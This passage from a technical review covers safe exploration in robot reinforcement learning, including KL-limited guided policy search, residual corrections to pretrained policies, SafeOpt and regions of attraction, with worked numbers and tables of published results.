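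The linear controllers can also fail during training. Zhang, Kahn and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Control Policies for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles with MPC-Guided Policy Search*, object that earlier guided policy search methods change the controller only between trials, which makes them "liable to fail catastrophically when the model is inaccurate". Because a drone that starts to tip over needs correcting immediately, their program recalculates the path continuously during the flight, using an approximate model that engineers supply in advance, and the network learns from the result. *PLATO* (2016) extends this approach by having the planner gradually imitate the network, so that the data cover the states the network will visit, while still avoiding the network's worst actions. In simulated flight, this led to substantially fewer crashes during training than earlier methods. The approach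 helps less with fitting a ring onto a peg, because nobody has a good model of the contact beforehand.

### Why later versions ran the network

By 2016, several groups were running the network on the robot during training because they wanted policies that worked from many start states. Each linear-Gaussian controller works only from its own start state, so the robot has to return to that state, with every object back in place, before each trial.

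*Reset-Free Guided Policy Search* (Montgomery, Ajay and colleagues, 2016) removed that requirement. A PR2 robot learned to put the claw of a toy hammer under a nail and to push a block that a person had placed at random before each trial. The network ran every trial because no linear controller existed for a new start state. The program then grouped similar trials, computed improved linear controllers for each group and trained the network to copy them, without ever running the linear controllers on the robot.

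*Path Integral Guided Policy Search* (Chebotar, Kalakrishnan and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways of training a network to open doors. When training used the same five door positions in every iteration, the final network opened 43.3% of 30 randomly placed doors. When the network ran the training trials itself and the door moved to new positions in each iteration, it opened 93.3%.

The team describes an untrained network as often unsafe or inefficient on a real robot, so they began with a person guiding the arm through the motion at five door positions. The linear controllers then ran for two iterations before the network took over. Afterwards, the team cut the network's learning rate to a fifth because it was forgetting door positions it had already learned. They also raised the exploration noise until the robot touched the handle in at least 10% of trials. Without contact, the sensor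 on the handle gave no information about success, so the robot would have learned nothing by cautiously staying away from objects.

Running the network also weakens the KL limit. In Montgomery and Levine's version, the limit keeps each new linear controller close to the current network, but the network then learns to copy several of these controllers at once and may do so badly. They derive a bound on how much this can raise the cost, but describe it as very loose. With a divergence of 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the bound is uninformative because it allows the total cost to rise by about fourteen times the highest cost a trial could have.

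They therefore also tested a more cautious rule for adjusting $\varepsilon$, which lowers $\varepsilon$ when the network itself performs worse than predicted. On a simulated peg task with the linear controllers running the trials, this rule reached only 22% success after six iterations, compared with 63% for the older rule. After twelve iterations, it led 93% to 71%. Caution about the network slowed early progress but seems to have helped later, though each figure averages only three runs.

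### Is a limit on change a safety measure?

The researchers mostly justify the limit by its effect on learning. In *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search*, Yahya, Li and colleagues (2016) taught four robots to open doors. They say the limit prevents the learning algorithm from diverging. Montgomery and colleagues likewise warn that a large $\varepsilon$ can cause unstable behaviour and a small one slows learning. A diverging controller is also dangerous, so the limit probably prevents some damage.

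A better argument for the KL limit as a safety measure is that it bounds how likely any event in a trial can become after an update, including events nobody thought of. If a glass breaks in 1% of trials under the old controller, the limit puts a ceiling on how often one can break under the new controller. An engineer who has seen a calm set of trials therefore has some reason to expect the next set to be calm too.

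With $\varepsilon = 1$, the ceiling allows a 1% risk to rise to 36% after a single update, and a one-in-a-million risk to rise to nearly 10%. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the 1% risk could rise only to 2.7%, but the torque shifts in the table above would be ten times smaller and learning would be correspondingly slower. Most updates would raise the risk far less than these worst cases. However, the figures assume that the program knows the true divergence, when in fact it calculates the divergence from the fitted model, which may be wrong about where the arm will go.

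The KL limit also keeps each update close to the previous controller, not to the original hold, so ten small updates can take the arm somewhere that one update could not. A fixed boundary around the glass would still be in place after the tenth. The KL limit is best regarded as a way to keep the model usable and give people time to notice trouble, and it does not replace knowing what the arm might hit.

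Recent work still restrains updates, often by other means. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) reports more than 100 training runs on an arm, a four-legged robot and a race car. It found that several measures, including smaller and less frequent policy updates, made it possible to reliably improve simulation-trained policies on hardware. The reasoning resembles that behind the PR2's limit. The policy learns from a critic, a network that estimates how good each action is, and at first the critic has not adapted to data from the real robot. *FORCE* (2026), which fine-tunes policies on a real arm, also finds that filtering the updates is necessary for good results. Both papers offer evidence that restrained updates help robots learn, but not that they reduce breakage.

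How the limit is enforced also matters. In simulated tests, *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) compares a limit built into the update with a separate penalty for exceeding it. The built-in limit kept the divergence close to the target of 0.1 throughout training, but with the penalty, the divergence drifted well above the target and the success rate fell. An engineer who relies on a penalty should therefore measure the actual divergence after each update.

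*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses a KL limit to keep the policy close to a model of what a human operator would do, instead of to the robot's own previous policy, which changes with each update. This makes small steps less likely to add up to a large departure. The limit applies in every state, not just on average over a trial. With fixed noise, it becomes a limit on the distance between the robot's average action and the human's, which is much easier to interpret than a divergence of 1. The task settings also include a space constraint, apparently a separate bound on where the arm may move.

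## Starting from a controller that already does part of the task

The PR2's cost fell slightly whenever the ring came closer to the peg, so the robot could learn even though its first controller did not attempt the task. Many newer systems use a simpler reward of 1 for a successful trial and 0 for a failed one. An arm that stays near its starting pose then scores 0 every time, so the rewards do not distinguish better actions from worse ones. A first policy that succeeds in 14% of trials, like one described below, has a 53% chance of succeeding at least once in five trials and a 95% chance in twenty.

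On paper, a controller that attempts the task can look almost the same as one that holds still. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) uses this rule to bring a gripper to the place where it has to insert a part:

$$u_t = -k\,(x_t - x^*)$$

This controller is the spring from the PR2's hold, but anchored at the goal $x^*$ instead of the start. The gripper begins 5 cm above the goal and arrives after about ten time steps. The vertical gain is about a third of the sideways gains, so the gripper centres itself before it comes down. The hold commands no torque at the start of the trial, whereas the goal-anchored spring gives its largest command then and drives the gripper toward the point of contact.

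### Controllers fitted to demonstrations

An engineer can get a competent first controller from recordings of a person or program doing the task. For linear-Gaussian controllers like the PR2's, the engineer uses regression to find the gains and fixed commands for each time step that best reproduce the demonstrator's actions.

The gains are the difficult part, because demonstrations that all follow the same path don't show how to return to it. Koomen (2020), in *Sample-efficient reinforcement learning for quadcopter flight control*, dealt with this by adding random noise to the commands of a programmed flight controller for a simulated four-rotor drone. The noise pushed the drone off course, and Koomen recorded how the flight controller tried to correct it. Koomen used forty noisy flights from each start state to fit 56 numbers per time step.

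People can also give the demonstrations. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Policies from Experience and Imitation*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2016) had an operator wearing a data glove control a virtual copy of a five-fingered robot hand. On a difficult grasping task, learning without demonstrations did not work well enough, and the demonstrated motions alone failed too easily when disturbed. Controllers that started from demonstrations and then learned by trial and error worked much better when the object's position changed.

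#### The Delft quadcopter simulation

Koomen's thesis at Delft University of Technology compares starting from a demonstrated controller with starting from a random one. The drone had 2.4 seconds to fly to a target, and guided policy search improved its controllers over 50 iterations. Koomen ran each setting five times, with 20 flights per iteration, and counted a flight as unstable if the drone was ever more than 6 m from the target.

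| First controllers | When the neural network began to fly | Unstable flights |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Iteration 10 | Nearly 100% at first, 75% at the end |
| Fitted to good demonstrations | Iteration 10 | None |
| Fitted to demonstrations aimed 0.25 m off along each axis | Iteration 10 | None |
| Fitted to demonstrations aimed 1 m off along each axis | Iteration 10 | Sudden rise around iteration 6 |
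| Good demonstrations, network also pre-trained on them | Iteration 1 | About 50% at first, falling until iteration 12, then rising |
| Good demonstrations, network not pre-trained | Iteration 1 | About 90% at first, falling to about 3% |

Starting from demonstrations helped enormously, but it did not protect the drone in every setting. Koomen suspects that a change in the KL limit caused the rise in unstable flights in the fourth row. For the first few iterations, the limit kept each new controller close to the previous one. After that, it kept each controller close to the neural network, which pulled the controllers toward the network's mistakes if the network was a poor copy. Very noisy demonstrations led to a similar rise.

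The last two rows are harder to explain. The pre-trained network flew better at first but became less stable later, while the untrained one steadily improved. Waiting longer before using the network didn't always help. When Koomen doubled the delays and left out the pre-training, about 18% of flights were unstable from the tenth iteration onward. One failed run in five would produce roughly that figure, so it may have been bad luck.

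The comparison in the first two rows is little help in deciding whether an arm should start with a demonstration or a hold. A drone with its motors off falls 6 m in about 1.1 seconds, so doing nothing would count as unstable, whereas an arm with gravity compensation stays roughly where it is. The nearest equivalent for an arm would be a task that needs constant correction, such as balancing a tray of glasses. Koomen also measured distance from the target, not damage, and an arm can break a glass while staying within a few centimetres of its goal.

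The results about handing control to the network are more relevant to robot arms, because a half-trained network can destabilise them too. An engineer with a good demonstrated controller should therefore test the network separately before letting it run the robot.

### A learned correction on top of a hand-built controller

Residual learning keeps the competent controller and adds a learned correction to its output:

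$$u_t = \pi_H(s_t) + f_\theta(s_t)$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the fixed controller and $f_\theta$ is a neural network. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) traces the idea to a 1988 method called feedback error learning. Two groups independently combined it with deep reinforcement learning in 2018.

Silver and colleagues set the last layer of the network to zero, so the correction is zero in every state when training begins and the combined controller starts out as good as the hand-built one. In one of their simulated tasks, the robot had to pick up a hook and use it to drag a block, using noisy measurements of both positions. The hand-built controller succeeded about 15% of the time, and adding a learned correction raised this to about 80%. Learning from scratch never achieved more than a trivial success rate.

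*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (Johannink, Bahl and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on a real seven-jointed arm, which had to insert a block between two standing blocks without tipping them over. When the standing blocks were straight, the hand-built controller succeeded in all 20 trials. When they might be turned by 20 degrees, it succeeded in only 2 of 20, while the same controller with a learned correction succeeded in 15 of 20 after about three hours of training.

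It did this by gently nudging the blocks into line. The reward included a penalty for tilting them, but the robot still had to learn how hard it could push. The correction therefore added contact that the hand-built controller did not make on purpose. Johannink and colleagues also ran the arm under a compliant low-level controller that tolerated contact, so the hand-built controller was not the arm's only protection.

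They report that learning without the hand-built controller explored a wider set of states, which they describe as potentially dangerous on hardware. This is a good reason to prefer residual learning to learning from scratch, but they don't report how often the robot hit or broke anything with either method.

Even if the correction starts at zero, the robot's first trial can still differ from what the hand-built controller would do alone. Johannink and colleagues' program, for example, adds exploration noise at every step, including the first. *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge* (2021) found that starting with a small spread of random corrections greatly improved training in simulation, because the robot stayed close to its base controller early on.

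### Fine-tuning pretrained policies on real robots

Most recent work replaces the hand-built controller with a policy trained to imitate human demonstrations. Engineers then improve this base policy with trials on the real robot.

Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, trained a small network to correct the actions of a wheeled humanoid with two five-fingered hands. They froze the base policy, which plans several actions at a time, and the network corrected each action as the robot executed it. One base policy had learned from about 1,000 demonstrations but picked up a small woolly ball and put it in a box in only 14% of attempts. After 134 trials with that ball, success rose to 64%. The robot practised without human corrections, though a person reset the scene and marked each trial as a success or failure. The team set force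 limits at the wrists and used software to stop the robot from hitting itself.

Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, change the base policy's input rather than its output. A diffusion policy refines random numbers into an action over several steps. With the right settings, the same numbers in the same situation always give the same action, so the learner can steer the policy toward actions that work by choosing the numbers instead of drawing them at random. In some cases this raised the success rate from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 real trials.

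Letting a learner choose the input that a policy normally draws at random is an appealing way to explore cautiously, because every action still comes from a network trained on demonstrations. However, Wagenmaker and colleagues note that the actions match the demonstrator's only when the input follows its usual random distribution. When a learner chooses the input, the policy may produce actions that the demonstrator would rarely or never have taken.

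Researchers are also fine-tuning vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies of the same kind as GR00T. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) froze a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence and trained a small network to revise its suggested actions, penalizing large changes. On a screw-insertion task, success rose from 20% to 65%. The paper also describes RECAP, which retrains the entire model between rounds of practice and more than doubled throughput on jobs such as making espresso and folding laundry.

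*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest success rates. The researchers first trained a VLA on demonstrations until it succeeded in at least about 40% of attempts. During practice, the VLA generated actions, a small network made limited edits to them, and the robot executed whichever original or edited action had the highest estimated value. The VLA also kept learning during practice. On eight tasks, including flipping a 3D-printed egg and potting a pool ball, the final policies succeeded in all 30 test attempts after an average of 19 minutes of robot data.

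| Method | Task | Success before | Success after | Practice on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankile and colleagues | Woolly ball into a box | 14% | 64% | 134 trials, about 15 minutes |
| Ankile and colleagues | Passing a package between hands | 23% | 64% | 343 trials, about 76 minutes |
| Wagenmaker and colleagues | Best cases | 20% | 90% | Fewer than 50 trials |
| Xu and colleagues | Inserting a screw | 20% | 65% | Up to a few hours |
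| Dong and colleagues | Flipping an egg | 53% | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Dong and colleagues | Flower into a bottle | 47% | 100% | 14 minutes |
| Dong and colleagues | Pool shot | 77% | 100% | 18 minutes |

These results show that a few minutes or hours of practice can greatly improve a pretrained policy, but the rows don't compare the methods fairly because the tasks and starting policies differ. The improvements also don't always carry over to other tasks. When Dong and colleagues tried steering the noise on four of their own tasks, average success was 19.0 out of 30, compared with 18.8 before practice. They attribute this to the method's reliance on behaviour already present in the base policy. Even a policy that succeeds 30 times in a row on a task could still have a failure rate of up to about 10% on that task.

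The fastest results relied partly on human help. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, an operator watched the robot and could override its actions with a hand-held controller. Interventions were frequent early in training and fell to zero as the policy improved. The early trials had both a competent policy and an alert person, and readers cannot tell from the success rates how much each contributed to safety. The main results do not include counts of collisions or damaged objects.

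### Why skill can drop when learning starts

A robot that starts with a good policy can get worse before it gets better. Most of these methods change the policy to favour actions with a high estimated value, but the critic that makes these estimates usually starts untrained.

Suppose the base policy is already as good as possible, and any correction $r$ in one direction lowers the true value by $r^2$. An untrained critic might wrongly estimate the value as

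$$\hat Q(r) = -r^2 + e\,r$$

where $e$ is an error in its slope. The program then picks $r = e/2$ instead of zero, which costs $e^2/4$. At the best action the true slope is zero, so any slope the critic reports there is error. The better the base policy, the less the program has to gain from following an untrained critic.

Silver and colleagues saw this drop in simulation. In a block-pushing task, the hand-built controller began with a success rate of about 50%. The rate fell early in training, then quickly recovered and rose above its starting level. The same pattern appeared in their later tasks, and they attributed the drop to the poorly initialised critic.

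Their remedy was to train only the critic until its error fell below a threshold. A stricter threshold made the drop smaller but barely changed how long the robot took to learn the task, so they left the drop in their published results. That is reasonable in a simulator, where a few hundred extra failures do no damage. On a real robot, training the critic for longer first could prevent some broken glasses, even though it wouldn't speed up learning.

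A critic trained only on the base policy's usual actions would learn how good those actions are, but not what happens when the robot changes them slightly. Ankile and colleagues therefore begin with a period in which the robot follows the base policy with small random changes. These changes make the period somewhat less safe, but they let the critic learn about corrections before the program starts to use them.

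They also take several measures against estimates that are too high. They train a group of critics and use the lowest estimate from a random subset. They update the critics two to eight times per policy update, and half of every training batch comes from demonstrations. Layer normalisation, which keeps the critics from greatly overestimating the value of unfamiliar actions, was crucial to performance. On their harder simulated tasks, the success rates of some of the alternatives they tested fell to zero.

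Another option is to train the critic in advance. Xu and colleagues' method, Probe-Learn-Distill, trains it on recorded trials of the base policy before learning any correction. Dong and colleagues keep the unedited actions available so the robot can fall back on them, but the critic also decides when it does. If the critic's ratings were random, the robot would choose an edited action about half the time, and only the cap on the size of the edits would limit the harm.

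A policy's skill can also drop when it is trained without a critic. Dong and colleagues tested HG-DAgger, which retrains the policy to imitate human corrections and ignores reward. On the pool shot, success fell from 23 out of 30 to 14. They suggest that imitation has trouble with tasks that need fast or precise motion. On hanging a light bulb on a nail, success fell from 23 to 18, which could easily be chance.

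The timing of updates affects how much warning people get before a robot's behavior changes. The PR2's controller stayed the same throughout each iteration. Dong and colleagues' program can update its policy after every step, ten times a second, so the policy may change during a trial. They note that updating after each trial, or after a large batch, may better suit the safety requirements of a deployed robot.

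### When a competent start is not a safe one

A controller that succeeds in one setting may be unsafe in another. One of Silver and colleagues' hand-built controllers was nearly perfect at pushing a block across a table. When they cut the friction to about a fifth of its original value, it succeeded only 45% of the time, and its most common failure was pushing the block off the table, which a controller that held the robot still would not have done.

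A policy can also fail often without doing much harm. Ankile and colleagues' base policy failed in 86% of its attempts with the woolly ball, mostly because the hand hovered or missed its grasp. Someone choosing a first policy should therefore look at how it fails as well as how often. In Balaji and colleagues' tests, by contrast, GR00T usually opened the microwave door but rarely did so without damage.

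#### Demonstrations rarely show recovery

Ankile and colleagues trained their base policies only on successful demonstrations. This is common because people record demonstrations to show the robot what to do. But a set of smooth, successful pours contains few examples of what to do when a cup begins to slip. A critic that learns from these recordings has the same gap, so it may not recognise a state that leads to a spill.

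Koomen could supply the missing examples by adding noise to a programmed demonstrator, but this would be risky with a person controlling a real robot arm that is holding a cup of coffee. *Res-HIL* (2026) instead has people step in where the base policy fails, and uses their actions to learn corrections for those states. This produces the missing examples, but the robot has to start failing first, and someone has to intervene quickly enough to help it recover.

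#### A moving arm has more energy

Suppose a gripper would feel like a 2.6 kg object to someone it hit. Its kinetic energy is about 0.003 joules at 5 cm per second and about 0.3 joules, a hundred times as much, at 50 cm per second. A controller that holds cautiously would rarely reach the higher speed, but a policy that does the task at a useful pace might reach it on every trial.

Large policies can also react late. The VLA that Xu and colleagues used plans 50 actions, covering one second, and the robot typically carries out about the first 20 before it plans again from new camera images. Those 20 actions take about 0.4 seconds, in which a gripper moving at 50 cm per second travels about 20 cm. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that the model also takes time to compute each response, while objects keep moving.

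A small correcting network can help by reacting more often than the base policy. Xu and colleagues' network worked in shorter stretches than the VLA. *From Imitation to Refinement* (2024) trained its corrections in simulation and applied one at every control step, while the base policy ran less often.

Learning may increase the speed further. With Xu and colleagues' method, the robot completed the hardest part of some tasks up to three times as fast. Some of that gain may come from fewer pauses and retries, but an arm that actually moved three times as fast would have nine times the kinetic energy. Ankile and colleagues found that policies trained without a base policy became faster and too aggressive for real use, and they call the base policy an "implicit safety constraint". It seems to have restrained how the robot moved, but it doesn't set a limit on speed or force.

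#### The correction grows

A correction that starts at zero has to grow if it is to improve anything. Engineers can penalise large corrections, as Xu and colleagues do, or cap them, as Dong and colleagues do. The difference matters when the critic is wrong. If the critic predicts that value will rise by $g$ for each unit of change, and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the square of the change, the best correction is

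$$r = \frac{g}{2\lambda}$$

A critic that exaggerates the benefit tenfold therefore produces a correction ten times as large. A cap holds however wrong the critic is.

How far a capped correction can move the gripper depends on the type of command. Ankile and colleagues' robot receives target joint angles. If the cap were 2 degrees at the shoulder, the correction could shift the target for a gripper 70 cm away by up to about 2.4 cm at any moment. Dong and colleagues' robot receives velocities, so corrections can add up over time. With a cap of 2 cm per second, the correction could carry the gripper 10 cm off course in five seconds unless the base policy steered it back. Under either cap, the gripper could still hit a glass 1 cm away.

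*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) also limits the direction of the corrections. People first correct the robot by hand, and the program finds the few combinations of joint movements that account for most of their corrections. In each of three tasks, two or three combinations accounted for at least 96% of the squared size of the corrections. The learner may then adjust only those combinations, on a scale set by the human corrections. This rules out many strange motions, but a permitted correction can still come at the wrong moment.

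A practical advantage of a pretrained or hand-built controller is that engineers can run it with learning switched off and count how many trials cause damage. If 30 trials cause none, they can be fairly confident that the risk is below about 10% per trial, and a few hundred would give a much tighter limit. If the learned correction starts at zero and there is little exploration noise, this evidence applies almost exactly to the first learning trial. It becomes less relevant as the correction grows, so the engineers would need to repeat the test during training.

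## Starting inside a region shown to be safe

The PR2's first controller relied on an unproved assumption that everything near the starting pose was safe. Other methods assume less, often only that one controller setting is safe, and use measurements to work out which other settings are safe. The first trial still depends on human judgement, but the robot runs each later trial only if a calculation indicates that it is safe.

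### SafeOpt

Yanan Sui and colleagues published the best-known of these methods, SafeOpt, in 2015. It tunes a few numbers in a controller, such as two gains, without a model of how the robot moves. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause modified SafeOpt and were the first to apply it to a real robot, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015).

The engineer supplies a list of candidate settings, one setting known to be safe, a score $J$ that the robot measures in each trial, and the lowest acceptable score, $J_{\min}$. The program predicts the scores of untried settings with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings tend to have similar scores. For each setting $a$, the model gives an expected score $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(a)$, which is small near settings the robot has tried and grows with distance from them. The program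 turns these into a lower and an upper bound:

$$l(a) = \mu(a) - \beta\,\sigma(a), \qquad u(a) = \mu(a) + \beta\,\sigma(a)$$

It then repeats four steps:

1. Count a setting as safe if its lower bound is at least $J_{\min}$.
2. Among the safe settings, find those that could turn out to be the best, and those where a good result would allow the program to count more settings as safe.
3. Run whichever of these settings has the widest gap between its bounds.
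4. Add the measured score to the model.

#### An example with one gain

Suppose an engineer is tuning a single position gain in steps of 0.1, starting from a cautious 2.0. The score rewards fast, accurate motion, and the lowest acceptable score is 0. Before the first trial, the model expects a score of 0 at every gain, with a standard deviation of 1. The measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\beta$ is 2. The model also needs an assumption about how similar the scores at two gains are. If the gains are $r$ apart, let their correlation be

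$$\left(1 + \frac{\sqrt3\, r}{\ell}\right) e^{-\sqrt3\, r/\ell}$$

with a length scale $\ell$ of 1. Scores at gains 0.3 apart then have a correlation of 0.90.

The first trial scores 1.0. At a gain of 2.3, the predicted score is now 0.895 with a standard deviation of 0.437, so the lower bound is 0.02 and the gain just passes. At 2.4, the predicted score is 0.838 with a standard deviation of 0.539, which gives a lower bound of −0.24. The robot is not allowed to try 2.4 yet, although its predicted score is nearly as high as that of 2.0.

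| Trial | Gain | Measured score | Gains that then count as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 to 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.8 to 2.9 |

The good second result extends the safe range by 0.4 at the upper end, while the weaker third result extends it by only 0.2. A gain of 1.7 leaves the safe set after the second trial because scores now seem to fall in that direction. The original SafeOpt never removes a setting from the safe set, but the modified version can. If the engineer stopped here, the program would recommend 2.3, which has the highest lower bound.

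### Tests on a drone and on a robot arm

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor drone. The method tuned two gains that determined how the drone tilted when moving one metre sideways. It chose from 10,000 pairs of gains between −0.6 and 0.1, and the researchers deliberately included positive gains that were certain to cause a crash. The drone started with gains of (−0.4, −0.4) and flew poorly but stably. In 30 five-second flights, the method found a much faster and smoother controller without trying any setting below the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which uses the same kind of model but no safe set, would have started with (0.1, 0.1), where the model was most uncertain and the drone was unstable.

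The drone did crash in a later experiment, described in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016). The team scored a different controller by its tracking error and used a threshold on the same score to define safety. The program counted aggressive settings as safe because they follow a target closely, but these settings also amplify sensor noise, a danger the threshold did not measure. The team stopped after the first serious crash.

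They then added a separate limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's rotation, with its own Gaussian process. The program stayed within both limits while still improving the controller. It could also use results from slow flights to predict which settings would be safe at higher speeds. The drone began by flying a circle of 1 m radius at 1 m/s and worked up to 1.8 m/s.

The method has also worked on a real arm. In *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) had a seven-jointed Franka arm reach a point without hitting an obstacle. They tuned its stiffness in three directions, from zero to 1.2 times the manufacturer's values, and used the manufacturer's controller as the first safe setting. Their method, CoLSafe, replaces the Gaussian process with a simpler local average. It had no failures and improved the controller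 faster than SafeOpt. In simulation, SafeOpt eventually found a larger safe set, but by the last of 410 trials it needed about an hour to choose the next setting, while CoLSafe needed 12 seconds.

This was a fairly gentle test, because the arm could never become more than 20% stiffer than under a controller its manufacturer already supplies. Baumann and colleagues point out that the first setting could also be one that barely moves the arm, which is close to the PR2's hold. SafeOpt could grow a safe set from there, but only if a chain of safe settings connects the hold to a controller that does the task.

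### The states a controller can return from

SafeOpt estimates which controller settings are safe. Another approach is to fix the controller and determine which states are safe under it. The region of attraction is the set of states from which a controller brings the robot back to rest at its target. A robot that starts in this region stays there unless something disturbs it.

In the earlier example of a 1 kg mass held 30 cm above a joint, suppose the motor can produce at most 1 N·m. Gravity's torque grows as the mass leans, and beyond about 20° it overpowers the motor. At a lean of 10°, a mass already falling outward faster than about 55° per second will topple even at full motor torque. The region of attraction is therefore a set of combinations of angle and speed. It also depends on facts the engineer may have wrong, such as the mass. If the mass is really 1.2 kg, the motor can bring it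 back from rest only within about 16°.

Control engineers find such regions with a Lyapunov function, $v(x)$, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Suppose that $f$ gives the next state and $\pi$ is the policy. If

$$v\big(f(x, \pi(x))\big) < v(x)$$

for every state other than the target where $v(x) \le c$, then the robot cannot leave that set and eventually comes to rest. A machine's energy is often a good candidate for $v$, as in the earlier argument about springs and dampers. The remaining cost from an LQR calculation is another.

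A learning robot does not know $f$ exactly. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) showed how a robot can explore the region and, with high probability, never leave it. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues also improve the policy as the robot explores. They start with a rough model and a controller that is stable in a small region, and use a Gaussian process to learn the model's errors. The program divides the states into a grid and finds the largest $c$ for which $v$ falls at every grid point, even under the pessimistic prediction. The robot then gathers data where the model is least certain, taking only actions that should keep it inside the region. Better data makes the predictions less pessimistic, so the program can improve the policy and widen the region.

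They tested this on a simulated pendulum with limited torque. The rough model had too low a mass and no friction, so the first controller pushed too weakly and was stable only in a small region. After 50 data points the region was much larger, and the pendulum had never fallen.

### Handing over to a recovery controller

A robot exploring near the edge of a safe region needs a controller that can bring it back. This recovery controller takes over when the learner gets too close to the edge. In the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues, the current policy serves as the recovery controller, because the safe region is defined as the states from which that policy can return the system to rest.

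With a recovery controller, a search can also cross gaps between safe settings. A soft arm and a stiff arm might both avoid a glass while an arm of medium stiffness swings into it. SafeOpt would never get from one safe setting to the other. In a hardware test, *GoSafe* (2021) found a second safe area containing a controller slightly better than the best in the first. A comparison method that accepted unsafe trials failed 10 times in one search and 7 times in another.

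In *GoSafeOpt*, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to robots with more complicated states and tested it on a real Franka arm that had to follow a path safely. They report that it performed considerably better than SafeOpt.

The program first explores as SafeOpt does and records every state the arm passes through. If a controller once continued safely from some state, the program can use it as a recovery controller there later. When the program tries a setting outside the safe set, it monitors the arm and switches to one of these controllers unless the arm is sufficiently likely to still be safe at the next measurement. At 50 cm per second and 20 measurements a second, a gripper moves 2.5 cm between measurements, so the program would have to switch at least that far from a glass.

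Reusing old controllers in this way protects only against harm that depends on the robot's state at a single moment, such as its distance to an obstacle. Sukhija and colleagues exclude harm that accumulates. A robot could recover safely from every state it visits and still wear down its gears, as Leo did.

### SafeExplorer

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, July 2026) combines a recovery controller with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. All the experiments were in simulation, with three walking or running robots. The designers define the safe region by hand, as a limit on how far the body's height and tilt may differ from standing upright, and the limit loosens during training. When the robot leaves the region, the recovery controller, which is trained separately, takes over and tries to return it to a stable stance.

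This creates a problem for learning, because some of the recorded actions are not the learner's own. SafeExplorer leaves those actions out when it updates the policy, but still counts their consequences. It also trains the policy to imitate the recovery controller, but only on successful recoveries.

The table gives averages over ten runs for each robot.

| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO alone | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction if the recovery controller's training counts |
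|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21 times |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

On Ant, SafeExplorer earned an average reward of 2,698, compared with 259 for PPO. On the other two robots it scored 3,855 and 5,509, matching or exceeding PPO. CPO, which limits falls with a constraint and has no recovery controller, led to about as few falls as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah and Ant but earned less reward. On Go1, the robot fell 37,364 times with CPO, more than with PPO.

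The last column is the fairer comparison for anyone who does not already have a recovery controller. For Ant, it implies roughly 18,000 falls just to train that controller. Engineers could train it in simulation, where falls are harmless, but they would then rely on a controller that had never stopped a real robot from falling.

Recovery can also fail. On Ant, 8.7% of interventions ended in a fall. If interventions were independent, the chance of at least one fall in ten would be about 60%. SafeExplorer worked despite these failures mainly because it imitated only the successful recoveries. All ten runs reached the target reward with that filter, compared with at most two without it. On a fourth robot, Walker2D, weak recovery controllers were worse than none, leading to about three times as many falls as PPO alone. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a recovery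 controller succeeds before training with it.

Even 830 falls would probably destroy a real robot, and the researchers say they aim to reduce falls, not eliminate them. They leave manipulation to future work. Recovery is also harder to define for an arm, since even returning to its starting pose can cause a collision.

### What the guarantees cover

The proofs behind these methods cover different things. In the first three rows, the guarantee holds with a high probability that the user chooses.

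| Method | What the proof covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Every setting the robot tries has a true score above the threshold | Any danger the score does not measure |
| Region of attraction | The robot stays where its controller can bring it back to rest | Obstacles inside the region |
| GoSafeOpt | The robot meets its constraints throughout every trial, including trials that end in a handover | Harm that accumulates |
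| SafeExplorer | The basic learning rule correctly accounts for the recovery controller's actions | The number of falls |

The omission in the second row is serious for an arm, because a controller that always returns the arm to rest may still make it hit a glass on the way. The engineer would therefore have to choose a region with no glasses in it.

The first three guarantees also depend on several assumptions, and an engineer can check some of them much more easily than others.

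#### The first safe setting

SafeOpt assumes that the first setting is safe without testing it. If that assumption is wrong, the first trial is dangerous. Engineers can get this setting from a simulator, basic physics, careful hardware tests or an existing controller. In their simulations, Baumann and colleagues obtained controllers using LQR and a simplified model. They expected these controllers to be suboptimal but good enough for a safe start.

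A setting that is safe with an empty gripper may be unsafe with a full kettle. In their work on safety constraints, Berkenkamp and colleagues handle changing conditions by assuming that the program always has at least one setting known to be safe for the current condition. If it doesn't, it has to stop and request an expert's input.

#### Smoothness

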